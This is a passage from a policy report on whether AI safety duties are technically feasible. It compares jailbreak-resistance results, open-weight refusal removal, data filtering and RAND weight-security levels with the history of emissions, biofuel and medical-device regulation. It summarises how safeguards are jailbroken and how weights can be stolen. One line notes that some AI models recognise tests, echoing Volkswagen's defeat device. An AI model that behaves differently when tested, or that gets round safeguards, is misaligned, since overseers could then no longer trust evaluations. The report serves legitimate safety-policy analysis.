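Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in defences. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A developer therefore cannot expect greater general ability alone to make a model resistant to attack, and a regulator can reasonably ask a company with weak safeguards to match its competitors.

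Expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The testers had years of practice, so a novice would probably take much longer. But seven hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, which would not deter a group with millions of dollars. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without any expertise until the developer fixes it. A better measure would combine the cost of finding a jailbreak with how long it keeps working.

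Developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's screening classifiers with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by about 24% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 4.4% success rate would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the company banned the account after five, the chance would be about 20%. Real attempts are not independent, since a skilled attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows why detecting and banning abusers matters as much as blocking single requests.

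Anthropic also let the public attack the system in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. This test is stronger evidence than the fixed list of prompts because participants could adapt, and it agrees with the government's finding that determined people eventually get past the safeguards.

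*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refuses honest users less often, rejecting 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a service with ten million requests a day, that is about 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. The developers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

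Safeguards that eventually fail can still be worth requiring. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by patching software that a new model could break into. The institute estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by four to eight months, which limits how much time the defences can provide.

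### Safeguards on open-weight models

Users who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out its filters, just as they can leave out a watermark. They can also train the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot patch copies it has already released. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The main alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data of several small models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with other protections, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous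 information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain.

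Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology because it draws on general programming skill, which customers want. The score also does not measure how well the model would do after someone trained it on the missing material. Data filtering is therefore a promising partial method for narrow bodies of knowledge, but much weaker for skills that overlap with ordinary work.

EU law partly accepts these limits. Under recital 12, the corrections expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, including whether it was released as open source. The Code of Practice exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available for download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

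### RAND's five levels of protection for weights

Developers and governments usually describe the security of closed models with a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scale. It defines five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and sets a security level to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
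|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

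*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the research, reports 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Some are technical, such as planting flawed code in software that the developer uses. Others target people, through bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired, so a developer with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to an employee with the right password.

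Companies do not publish the level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were completing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. One expert's estimate is weak evidence, but no public audit contradicts it. Anthropic commits to protections below level 4 and recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry.

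In 2024, RAND researchers judged that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers (level 5) was "currently not feasible", SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky reached the same conclusion two years later. Intelligence agencies' losses support this view. In 2016 and 2017, outsiders published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency and the CIA, which have far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company.

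### What level 5 would take

A group of security specialists, including staff from frontier developers, is trying to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard. The weights would stay in guarded enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed code could run there, and only people with the highest clearance could enter alone.

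One of the draft's safeguards physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave. As an illustration, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. Over a link of 10 billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. Over a link limited to 100,000 bits per second, copying would take about two and a half years, even if every other defence had failed.

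The same limit would make the model almost useless as a public product. At roughly four bytes per token, the slow link carries about 3,000 tokens per second, enough to serve about 60 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. Thiergart and colleagues therefore design mainly for a laboratory that uses its best models for its own research. Level 5 may become possible for such a model long before it does for a chatbot with a hundred million users.

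Even the isolated version needs hardware that is not yet on sale. The chips would have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer or physically tampers with the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate with its suppliers now.

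More money may not solve other problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a leading state. If the links can't be secured, developers would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. In their draft, they also call for screening all incoming data for hidden attacks, but acknowledge that the best available methods fail against sophisticated adversaries.

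Even if the weights were protected, a rival could still copy the ideas behind them. Later work by RAND extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better. These are much harder to contain than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and employees' memories.

Companies also have too little reason to pay for the higher security levels on their own. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model could cause. This is an argument for public funding or a legal requirement, even where the engineering is well understood.

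### Verdicts by attacker strength

The table gives the position for closed models in December 2026.

| Attacker | Preventing misuse through the product | Preventing theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs with published methods | Achievable now | Achievable now (levels 1 and 2) |
| Skilled individuals, criminal groups and insiders | Achievable now as a duty to raise the cost in well-defended subjects such as biology; achievable with research elsewhere | Achievable now (level 3) |
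| Well-resourced groups and routine state operations | Achievable with research | Achievable with research (level 4) |
| Top-priority operations by leading states | Likely infeasible | Achievable with research for isolated models; likely infeasible for models that serve the public online (level 5) |
| Every attacker, without exception | Likely infeasible | Likely infeasible |

Confidence in these classifications is high for the duty to stop amateurs and the duty to stop every attacker. It is moderate for level 3, which some developers appear to be reaching but have not publicly proved, and low for level 4, where much of the remaining work may be costly engineering rather than research. Level 4 would move to "achievable now" if an independent team spent a year and $10 million attacking a developer's systems and failed to obtain the weights. For misuse, the equivalent evidence would be a safeguard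 that well-funded outside experts failed to defeat over several months, both in biology and in other subjects.

For open-weight models, a duty to withhold a narrow body of dangerous knowledge is achievable with research, but a duty to stop users from removing refusals is likely infeasible. Confidence in the second rating is high because the developer doesn't control copies that users have downloaded. The ban on intimate images avoids this problem by excluding users who make significant technical modifications, though the Commission has not yet decided whether retraining a downloaded model counts as one.

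## How vehicle emissions law set limits that no car could meet

To protect a model's weights against the strongest states, developers will need chips that nobody yet sells. A legislature could wait for manufacturers to offer them, or it could set a deadline and expect industry to develop them in time. In 1970, the US Congress set deadlines for cutting car emissions. Its law is the best-known technology-forcing standard, and it made cars far cleaner even though the industry missed almost every deadline.

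Before the 1970 law, American limits on vehicle emissions depended on what existing technology could achieve. In the 1950s a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that the county could not require emission controls until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Federal laws of 1965 and 1967 also tied limits to existing technology, as Judge Leventhal (1973) recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the main court case on the 1970 law. Carmakers therefore had little reason to improve their controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the companies settled.

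### The limits and the one-year escape

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by the 1976 model year. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to enforce limits of 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Cars had to meet these limits for five years or 50,000 miles, and the maker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that did not. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said industries would be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

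Congress also provided an escape. The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if all four of these conditions held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
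- Neither a study by the independent National Academy of Sciences nor other information had indicated that the technology was available.

The second condition denied a delay to any company that had not tried to meet the limits. The third required companies to produce their own test data, which nobody else had. The fourth gave the EPA a source of advice independent of the carmakers. Only Congress could grant a longer delay.

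### The refusal and the court case

Volvo and four American companies applied for the suspension in spring 1972. The law gave the EPA 60 days to decide, and William Ruckelshaus, its head, refused all five applications on 12 May.

He had little direct evidence that the companies could comply. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. The agency therefore predicted how the cars would perform later:

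emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average factor of 0.80, which implied that the controls would improve with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass under the EPA's factor, emitting 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, but under the Academy's it would emit 0.75, almost twice the limit. General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the most promising device, so the EPA assessed a hypothetical car that combined the exhaust of a GM engine with the performance of devices tested mainly on Fords.

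The four American companies sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal accepted that the agency could rely on predictions, because engineers could keep improving the technology during the two years before production. But the only measurements favoured the companies, so the EPA had to show that its method of prediction was reliable. It had not explained several assumptions or justified disagreeing with the Academy, which had found that the necessary technology "is not available at this time".

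The court also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted a suspension that later proved unnecessary, the country would get one more year of somewhat dirtier cars, and the Academy expected the effect on total emissions to be small. If the EPA refused a suspension that later proved necessary, it would have to relax the limits at the last minute or shut down an industry that supported about one American job in seven, which nobody believed it would do. Late relaxation would hurt the company that had done most to comply. Ford was ahead of GM in the technology, and its cars would have performed worse because of their emission controls, while its competitors would no longer have needed those controls.

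Leventhal concluded that a mistaken refusal was the greater risk. He thought a limited exception made it easier to hold firm on the final deadline. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with sending the case back but doubted that judges could evaluate deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let opposing experts challenge its methods before it decided.

### Interim limits and catalytic converters

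Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973, although the technology had improved by then. His reasons appear in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Of the six cars from GM's latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the 1975 limits after that distance and two more almost did. He found that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass.

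Ruckelshaus was more worried about manufacturing. The industry would need more than ten million catalytic converters in the first year, and neither carmakers nor their suppliers had ever mass-produced them. GM warned of serious production problems. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, but two suppliers of converter parts agreed, even though they stood to gain financially from a strict deadline.

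A catalytic converter is a container in the exhaust system with a thin coating of metals such as platinum. The metals speed up reactions that turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead, which refiners added to petrol at the time, stops the metals from working, so the EPA issued a separate rule to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

Ruckelshaus set interim limits that most cars could meet without a converter. For California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set stricter limits that he expected to require converters on every new passenger car. That way, each manufacturer would learn to make converters on a small scale first. Even so, GM's chairman said he was "dismayed" by the interim limits, Time reported.

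Carmakers then put the new converters in many more cars than the EPA had expected. According to the National Research Council, about 81% of new cars sold nationwide in the 1975 model year had them.

Nitrogen oxides took longer to control because a converter has to remove oxygen from them, while it adds oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A later design, the three-way catalyst, does both, but only if the engine burns almost exactly 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. Keeping to that ratio takes an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that constantly adjusts the fuel. Three-way catalysts became common only in 1981.

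President Gerald Ford proposed keeping the existing limits through the 1981 model year, according to a document in the Ford Presidential Library. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides. The table combines figures from the EPA and from *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). All limits are federal and in grams per mile.

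| Pollutant | Car without controls | 1974 limit | Original target | 1975 interim limit | When the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 28 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, with waivers up to 7.0 for about a third of 1981 and 1982 cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

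The hydrocarbon target thus took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide target six years late, and the nitrogen oxides target 18 years late. But the interim limits alone roughly halved the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that a new car could emit. *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* (Carlson and Burtraw, 2019) reports that average carbon monoxide levels in American air have since fallen by 86%, though cars are not the only source.

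### What made the forcing work

Congress limited emissions, which instruments could measure. As Johnson (2016) explains in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, such rules specified a limit and a test procedure but let manufacturers choose the device. Honda, for example, planned to sell cars with a new type of engine that needed no catalytic converter. Every company ran the same test, so the EPA could compare their results and refuse to certify a model that failed.

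The National Research Council counts a standard as technology-forcing only if companies could meet it with technology that has already worked in experiments or pilot projects. The catalytic converter met that condition by 1972. In the categories used for AI duties, the 1975 limits were achievable with research, and most of the remaining research was on durability and mass production.

The catalytic converter needed unleaded petrol to work, and carmakers could not supply it. The EPA had authority over fuel as well as cars, so it could require oil companies to provide unleaded petrol.

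The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an information vacuum. To find out what was possible, the EPA held hearings and demanded documents from 13 vehicle manufacturers and from the companies that made converters. The small number of carmakers helped, because a regulator could not easily have done the same with thousands of firms.

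### Whether companies believed the deadline

A deadline also has to be credible. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emission limits with a rule from the same period that required airbags or similar automatic protection. The regulator wanted this protection for front seats by July 1973, but the airbag programme stalled and changed course repeatedly. Gerard and Lave argue that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects which technologies result.

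In earlier work they attributed the difference mainly to credibility. Carmakers needed an act of Congress to delay the emission limits for long, whereas the road safety agency could postpone its own rule, so lobbying the agency was more likely to succeed. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this explanation gives too little weight to the technology. A carmaker may be able to introduce an airbag or a converter without solving the engineering problems it shares with its suppliers. Both explanations are plausible, and two cases are too few to distinguish between them.

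Differences in the carmakers' research spending give the credibility argument some support. GM and Ford invested heavily in emissions research, while Chrysler spent only 10% to 16% as much as they did, according to Chen and colleagues. Gerard and Lave, cited in the blog post *Regulator credibility*, suggested that Chrysler did not expect the EPA to enforce the law. If so, Chrysler was partly right, since it received the same extra year as the companies that had invested more.

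### California's electric car quota

In 1990 California's air regulator required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold in the state be emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. The lead-acid batteries of the time were heavy and usually gave a range of less than 100 miles.

The regulator dropped the 1998 quota in 1996. Brown found that by then it had changed its technical criteria for judging electric cars and how it assessed whether people would buy them. He attributes these changes to the regulator's own choices as well as to outside pressure.

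To meet a sales quota, a carmaker needs willing buyers as well as working technology. It can fit a catalytic converter to every car it builds, and few buyers will notice, but it cannot make them buy a battery car with a short range. Battery cars first exceeded a tenth of new-car sales in California in about 2022. The quota may have kept some research going, but much of the progress in batteries came from companies that made them for phones and laptops.

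### Fuel that nobody produced

In 2007 Congress required oil refiners to blend rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel into the country's fuel. This biofuel is made from material such as straw and wood chips. The quota was 100 million gallons for 2010, 500 million for 2012 and 16 billion for 2022. Chemists could already make the fuel, but no company had made it cheaply in large amounts.

Congress told the EPA to lower the quota each year to the amount it expected producers to supply. Carlson and Burtraw say Congress required this yearly revision because it could not foresee what would be feasible. The EPA's forecasts were also far too high. It expected several million gallons in both 2010 and 2011, but producers supplied none that counted. It forecast 8.65 million gallons for 2012, and they supplied about 20,000. Refiners had to buy credits from the government to cover the shortfall.

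In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's forecast of biofuel production for 2012. The EPA had deliberately leaned towards a high figure to encourage investment, but the court held that the law required a neutral estimate. The court also distinguished the quota from earlier technology-forcing rules, which penalized companies that could develop the technology themselves. The biofuel quota penalized refiners, who could not make biofuel producers succeed. For 2022 the EPA eventually required 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original quota, and most of that was gas from landfills and similar sources.

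### Volkswagen's test-recognising cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the American limit for nitrogen oxides only in the laboratory. The official test runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, with the steering wheel still. When Volkswagen's software detected these conditions, it turned the emission controls fully on, and it reduced them on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In September 2015 the EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. A car emitting 40 times a limit of 0.07 grams per mile would emit 2.8 grams per mile, close to what the law allowed in 1975. Volkswagen admitted about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

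Regulators already bought cars from their owners and tested them, but they normally ran the same laboratory procedure, so the software could detect those tests too. The EU has since added tests on public roads. A standard test makes a limit enforceable, but a dishonest company can also use it to work out exactly which conditions its product has to detect. Some AI models now detect tests even though nobody programmed them to.

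### How the predictions turned out

Companies that face a strict limit have an obvious reason to call it impossible, and regulators have a reason to sound confident.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Carmakers (1973): converter technology cannot yet meet the 1975 limits | Three of six GM test cars had just done so, but the limits applied nationwide only from 1980 and 1981 |
| GM (1973): putting converters on all 1975 cars would probably cause serious production problems | Carmakers put them on about 81% of 1975 cars |
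| Chrysler (1973): the controls could cost a driver $1,300 over five years | The Academy estimated $160 more per car than in 1973, before fuel and maintenance |
| Chrysler (1973): no known company can meet both the 1975 and the 1976 limits | The 1976 limit for nitrogen oxides took effect in 1994 |
| EPA (1972): companies can probably meet the 1975 limits on time | Never tested, because the EPA suspended them |
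| EPA (2012): producers will supply 8.65 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel | About 20,000 gallons |

The cost figures are not directly comparable, because Chrysler's included fuel and maintenance. Later evidence also suggests that Chrysler exaggerated. Chen and colleagues report estimates of $875 to $1,350 per car, in 2002 prices, for the much stricter controls of 1981. Chrysler's $1,300 is about $5,300 in those prices. Chen and colleagues also found that carmakers usually overestimated costs and regulators usually underestimated them, and that the carmakers' errors were larger.

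The companies in these cases were often right that they could not meet a deadline. Carmakers could not meet the nitrogen oxide limit by 1976, as they had said, and refiners were right about biofuel. Companies were less reliable about cost, and they were wrong whenever they implied that cars could never become so clean. A regulator should therefore ask a company that calls a duty infeasible whether it means that it cannot comply by the deadline, at a reasonable cost, or at all.

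This record comes from a handful of cases, and people remember the catalytic converter because it worked, so someone who studied only that case would overestimate how often laws succeed in forcing new technology. Buzbee (2010), in *Clean Air Act Dynamism and Disappointments*, counts technology-forcing provisions among the effective parts of the Act, but adds that agencies stall when laws set optimistic goals and provide too little money or time. A less famous part of the 1970 Act required the EPA to base limits for hazardous air pollutants on health, whatever technology was available. Carlson and Burtraw write that this did not work, and that regulation succeeded only after Congress switched to technology-based limits in 1990.

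### Which conditions hold for AI duties

Few AI duties meet all the conditions that helped the EPA.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Survival of watermarks, training compute, share of planted errors that recruiters catch | Absence of harmful goals |
| Standard test | Nowhere yet, though a fixed list of audio distortions could become one | Dangerous capabilities, especially when models recognise the test |
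| Technology that works in experiments | Audio watermarks, removal of narrow dangerous knowledge from training data | Secure counters of operations on chips, which have no working prototype |
| Control over supporting products | Shared watermark detectors, which the companies that mark content can build | Secure chips, if the law binds only AI developers |
| Few firms | The most capable general-purpose models, with perhaps five to 15 providers | Hiring software and other high-risk systems |
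| Credible deadline | Marking of AI-generated content, now in force | High-risk rules, which the EU has already postponed |

Audio watermarking is the closest match to the car case, because researchers have already assembled a set of distortions to test it against. A legislature could require that by 2030 a detector recognise, say, 95% of marked recordings after each distortion, with a stated false alarm rate. Companies could choose their own method, and an inspector could measure the result. To catch detectors that do well only on the official test, as Volkswagen's cars did, the inspector would also need recordings that people had altered in everyday use.

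A deadline for protecting model weights from leading states would be harder to design because AI developers depend on chip manufacturers, much as refiners depended on biofuel producers. Penalising only the developers would repeat the mistake of the biofuel quota. The law could instead put a matching duty on the supplier, as the EPA did with its rule on unleaded petrol.

Duties to resist attack differ more fundamentally from emissions limits because attackers study each new safeguard and look for a way around it, whereas the chemistry of exhaust stays the same when engineers improve a converter. A car that passes this year will pass the same test next year if its parts last, but a developer could meet a limit on successful jailbreaks in March and miss it in April without changing anything.

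AI also changes faster than cars did. Carmakers in the 1970s planned models five to seven years ahead, so Congress could know roughly how many product generations would pass before a deadline. The timing of progress in AI is harder to predict, as the sudden advance in formal verification showed. A legislature that sets a 2032 deadline for AI could easily require something that is still impossible by then, or something that every developer has been doing since 2028.

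Postponement would also have the effect that Leventhal feared for Ford. Companies that prepared for the original deadline of the EU's high-risk rules paid for work that slower competitors could put off, so they have less reason to prepare early for the next one.

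## How medical device law handles safety that is not yet proven

A company that invents an artificial heart valve has to show regulators that the valve is safe and effective before selling any. Until the science exists to show this, the company loses sales and some patients may go without a treatment that works. Under the emissions law, by contrast, American carmakers kept selling cars while they worked on cleaner ones, and the public breathed dirtier air for longer.

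### Risk classes and premarket approval

Congress set up the American system in 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts devices into three classes based on their risk and the controls needed for "a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", according to its *515 Program Initiative*.

| Class | Example | What the maker usually does before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bandage | Registers the device and follows general rules on manufacturing and labelling |
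| II | Powered wheelchair | Shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale |
| III | Heart valve | Obtains premarket approval with evidence about the device itself, usually from clinical trials |

Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe enough if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. A heart valve that kills some patients can therefore meet the safety test if it saves many more. A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is intended for. Both tests apply to the device's intended use, so the FDA can approve a valve for people too frail for open-heart surgery without deciding whether it is safe and effective for anyone else.

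A Class III device that fails the requirements cannot be marketed. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as "in effect, a private license" to sell one particular device. A new device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it, so its maker faces the strictest requirements until someone shows that lighter ones are enough.

Most devices do not go through premarket approval. In the 2022 fiscal year, the FDA's main device centre received 3,759 notifications claiming substantial equivalence and only 45 applications for premarket approval or for major changes to approved devices, according to the trade association AdvaMed (2023).

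### High-risk devices already on sale in 1976

When the law passed, doctors were already implanting pacemakers and other high-risk devices that had never gone through such a review. Congress let companies keep selling each type until the FDA called for evidence on it. Companies could also introduce new versions by showing that they were equivalent to the old ones (FDA 2012). Once the FDA called for evidence, companies had 90 days to apply for approval, or 30 months from the device's classification if that was later.

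This was supposed to be temporary, but in 2009 the FDA had still not made a final decision on 26 of the more than 170 types of device covered. The FDA's *515 Project Status* lists 25 decisions between 2011 and 2018, including implanted pacemakers in 2012 and metal-on-metal hip joints in 2016. In December 2018, 42 years after the law passed, the FDA had still not decided on a device that stimulates the brain with a weak current.

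Each decision takes several steps, including a meeting of outside experts and a round of public comments. Companies also had little reason to help, since they could keep selling their devices in the meantime. In August 1995 the FDA ordered makers of some of these devices to submit safety and effectiveness data within a year. By around the deadline, about 10% of them had responded, according to The Gray Sheet's *Preamendment Class III device classification*.

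A demand for evidence could keep a device out of general use for years. In 1991 the FDA required proof that silicone breast implants were safe, and in 1992, finding the evidence insufficient, it restricted them to clinical studies, mainly for women who had lost a breast to cancer. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that it had found no good evidence that the implants caused the immune diseases that first raised concern, but the FDA did not approve any for general use until 2006. The companies had sold the implants for decades without doing the studies that could have settled the question earlier.

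### Inhalers that depended on ozone-depleting gas

Asthma inhalers used to spray their medicine with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. The FDA approves inhalers as drugs, but the Clean Air Act treats them as medical devices when restricting CFCs. The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) explains how the agency phased out the most widely used CFC inhalers, which deliver albuterol, a drug that opens the airways during an asthma attack.

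In 1978 the FDA banned CFCs as propellants in the products it regulates but exempted five essential uses, one of which covered albuterol inhalers. The rule had no procedure for ending an exemption. The FDA added one in 2002, with four conditions:

- Substitutes with the same drug are on sale for the same illness and are about as convenient to use.
- Manufacturers can produce enough of them.
- Data exist on how they perform in ordinary use in the United States.
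- Patients who needed the old product are adequately served by the substitutes and other available products.

Several companies sold CFC albuterol inhalers, so the FDA required at least two substitutes. The first reached American pharmacies in 1996 and the second in February 2002. The FDA did not count a third, launched in December 2004, because there was too little data on its use. In 2005 the FDA decided that the two older substitutes would meet all four conditions in time, and it banned sales of CFC albuterol inhalers after 31 December 2008. The substitutes' manufacturers expected to be able to make about 60 million inhalers a year by the end of 2005, more than the market of about 50 million.

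Patients would have been slow to switch on their own, because a generic CFC inhaler cost $13.53 on average and a substitute $39.47, while the benefit of protecting the ozone layer was spread across the world and over decades. The FDA also argued that ending the exemption before the substitutes' patents expired would reward the companies that had developed them and encourage others to invest in ozone-safe technology.

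The CFC inhaler ban raised costs for patients. Insured patients paid an average of $13.60 out of pocket per prescription in 2004 and $25 just after the ban. Anupam Jena and colleagues found no effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma, according to MDedge's *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban*. They called for more research on uninsured people, who faced larger increases.

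The FDA was less careful with epinephrine inhalers, which Americans could buy without a prescription. *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Epinephrine)* (2008) ended their exemption from the CFC ban, effective 31 December 2011, because the FDA saw no substantial technical barrier to making them without CFCs. But no company had such a product ready, and the FDA did not approve one until November 2018. For almost seven years, people who had relied on nonprescription inhalers could not buy one. A regulator that waits until substitutes are on sale avoids this risk, but gives the makers of the old product less reason to replace it quickly.

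### Duodenoscopes that hospitals could not reliably clean

A duodenoscope is a flexible lighted tube that doctors pass through a patient's mouth to the top of the small intestine. Doctors in the United States use duodenoscopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year, and hospitals clean and reuse them. The FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes* reports that in autumn 2013 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alerted the agency to a possible link between these instruments and drug-resistant infections. Investigators later found that patients had caught infections even though hospitals had followed the manufacturers' cleaning instructions.

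The hospitals had followed the required process but had not achieved the intended result. Part of the problem was that a protective cap glued to the tip of the instrument kept brushes out of the crevices beneath it.

The FDA let hospitals keep using the instruments because the procedure can save lives and the great majority of procedures caused no harm. On 5 October 2015, it ordered the three manufacturers, Fujifilm, Olympus and Pentax, to measure contamination after cleaning in real hospitals. The manufacturers were slow, and in March 2018 the FDA sent all three warning letters for providing too little data.

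The studies' design assumed a contamination rate below 0.4%, as the FDA later disclosed. The interim rate for dangerous organisms such as *E. coli* was 3% in December 2018 and as high as 5.4% the following April, according to ACP's *New data show even higher rates of duodenoscope contamination* (2019). These are the final results, from the FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022):

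| Model | Cap | Samples with dangerous organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | Fixed | 4.1% (35 of 859) |
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | Fixed | 6.6% (56 of 850) |
| Pentax ED-3490TK | Fixed | 6.0% (48 of 794) |
| Fujifilm ED-580XT | Disposable | 1.1% |

Contamination rarely leads to infection, but the measured rates for the older models were more than ten times the assumed maximum. Separate studies found that hospital staff often had trouble understanding and following the cleaning instructions.

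Manufacturers reduced the problem by redesigning duodenoscopes with parts that hospitals throw away after each patient. The FDA cleared the first model with a disposable cap in September 2017 and advised hospitals to start switching in August 2019. By April 2022 no manufacturer was selling fixed-cap models in the United States, and two companies had clearance for fully disposable duodenoscopes. But even Fujifilm's newer model exceeded the rate that the studies had assumed for the old ones.

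The orders produced the measurements that regulators and manufacturers had lacked, but the final results took six and a half years. Patients bore the risk in the meantime, and most of them probably did not know that anyone was still measuring it.

### Europe's shortage of assessment bodies

In 2017 the European Union adopted its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. For all but the simplest devices, manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Certificates issued under the older, looser rules were due to expire by 26 May 2024.

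The notified bodies also had to qualify under the new rules, which took an average of 842 days. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 36 in 2022. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. At that pace they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but 17,095 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of that year alone.

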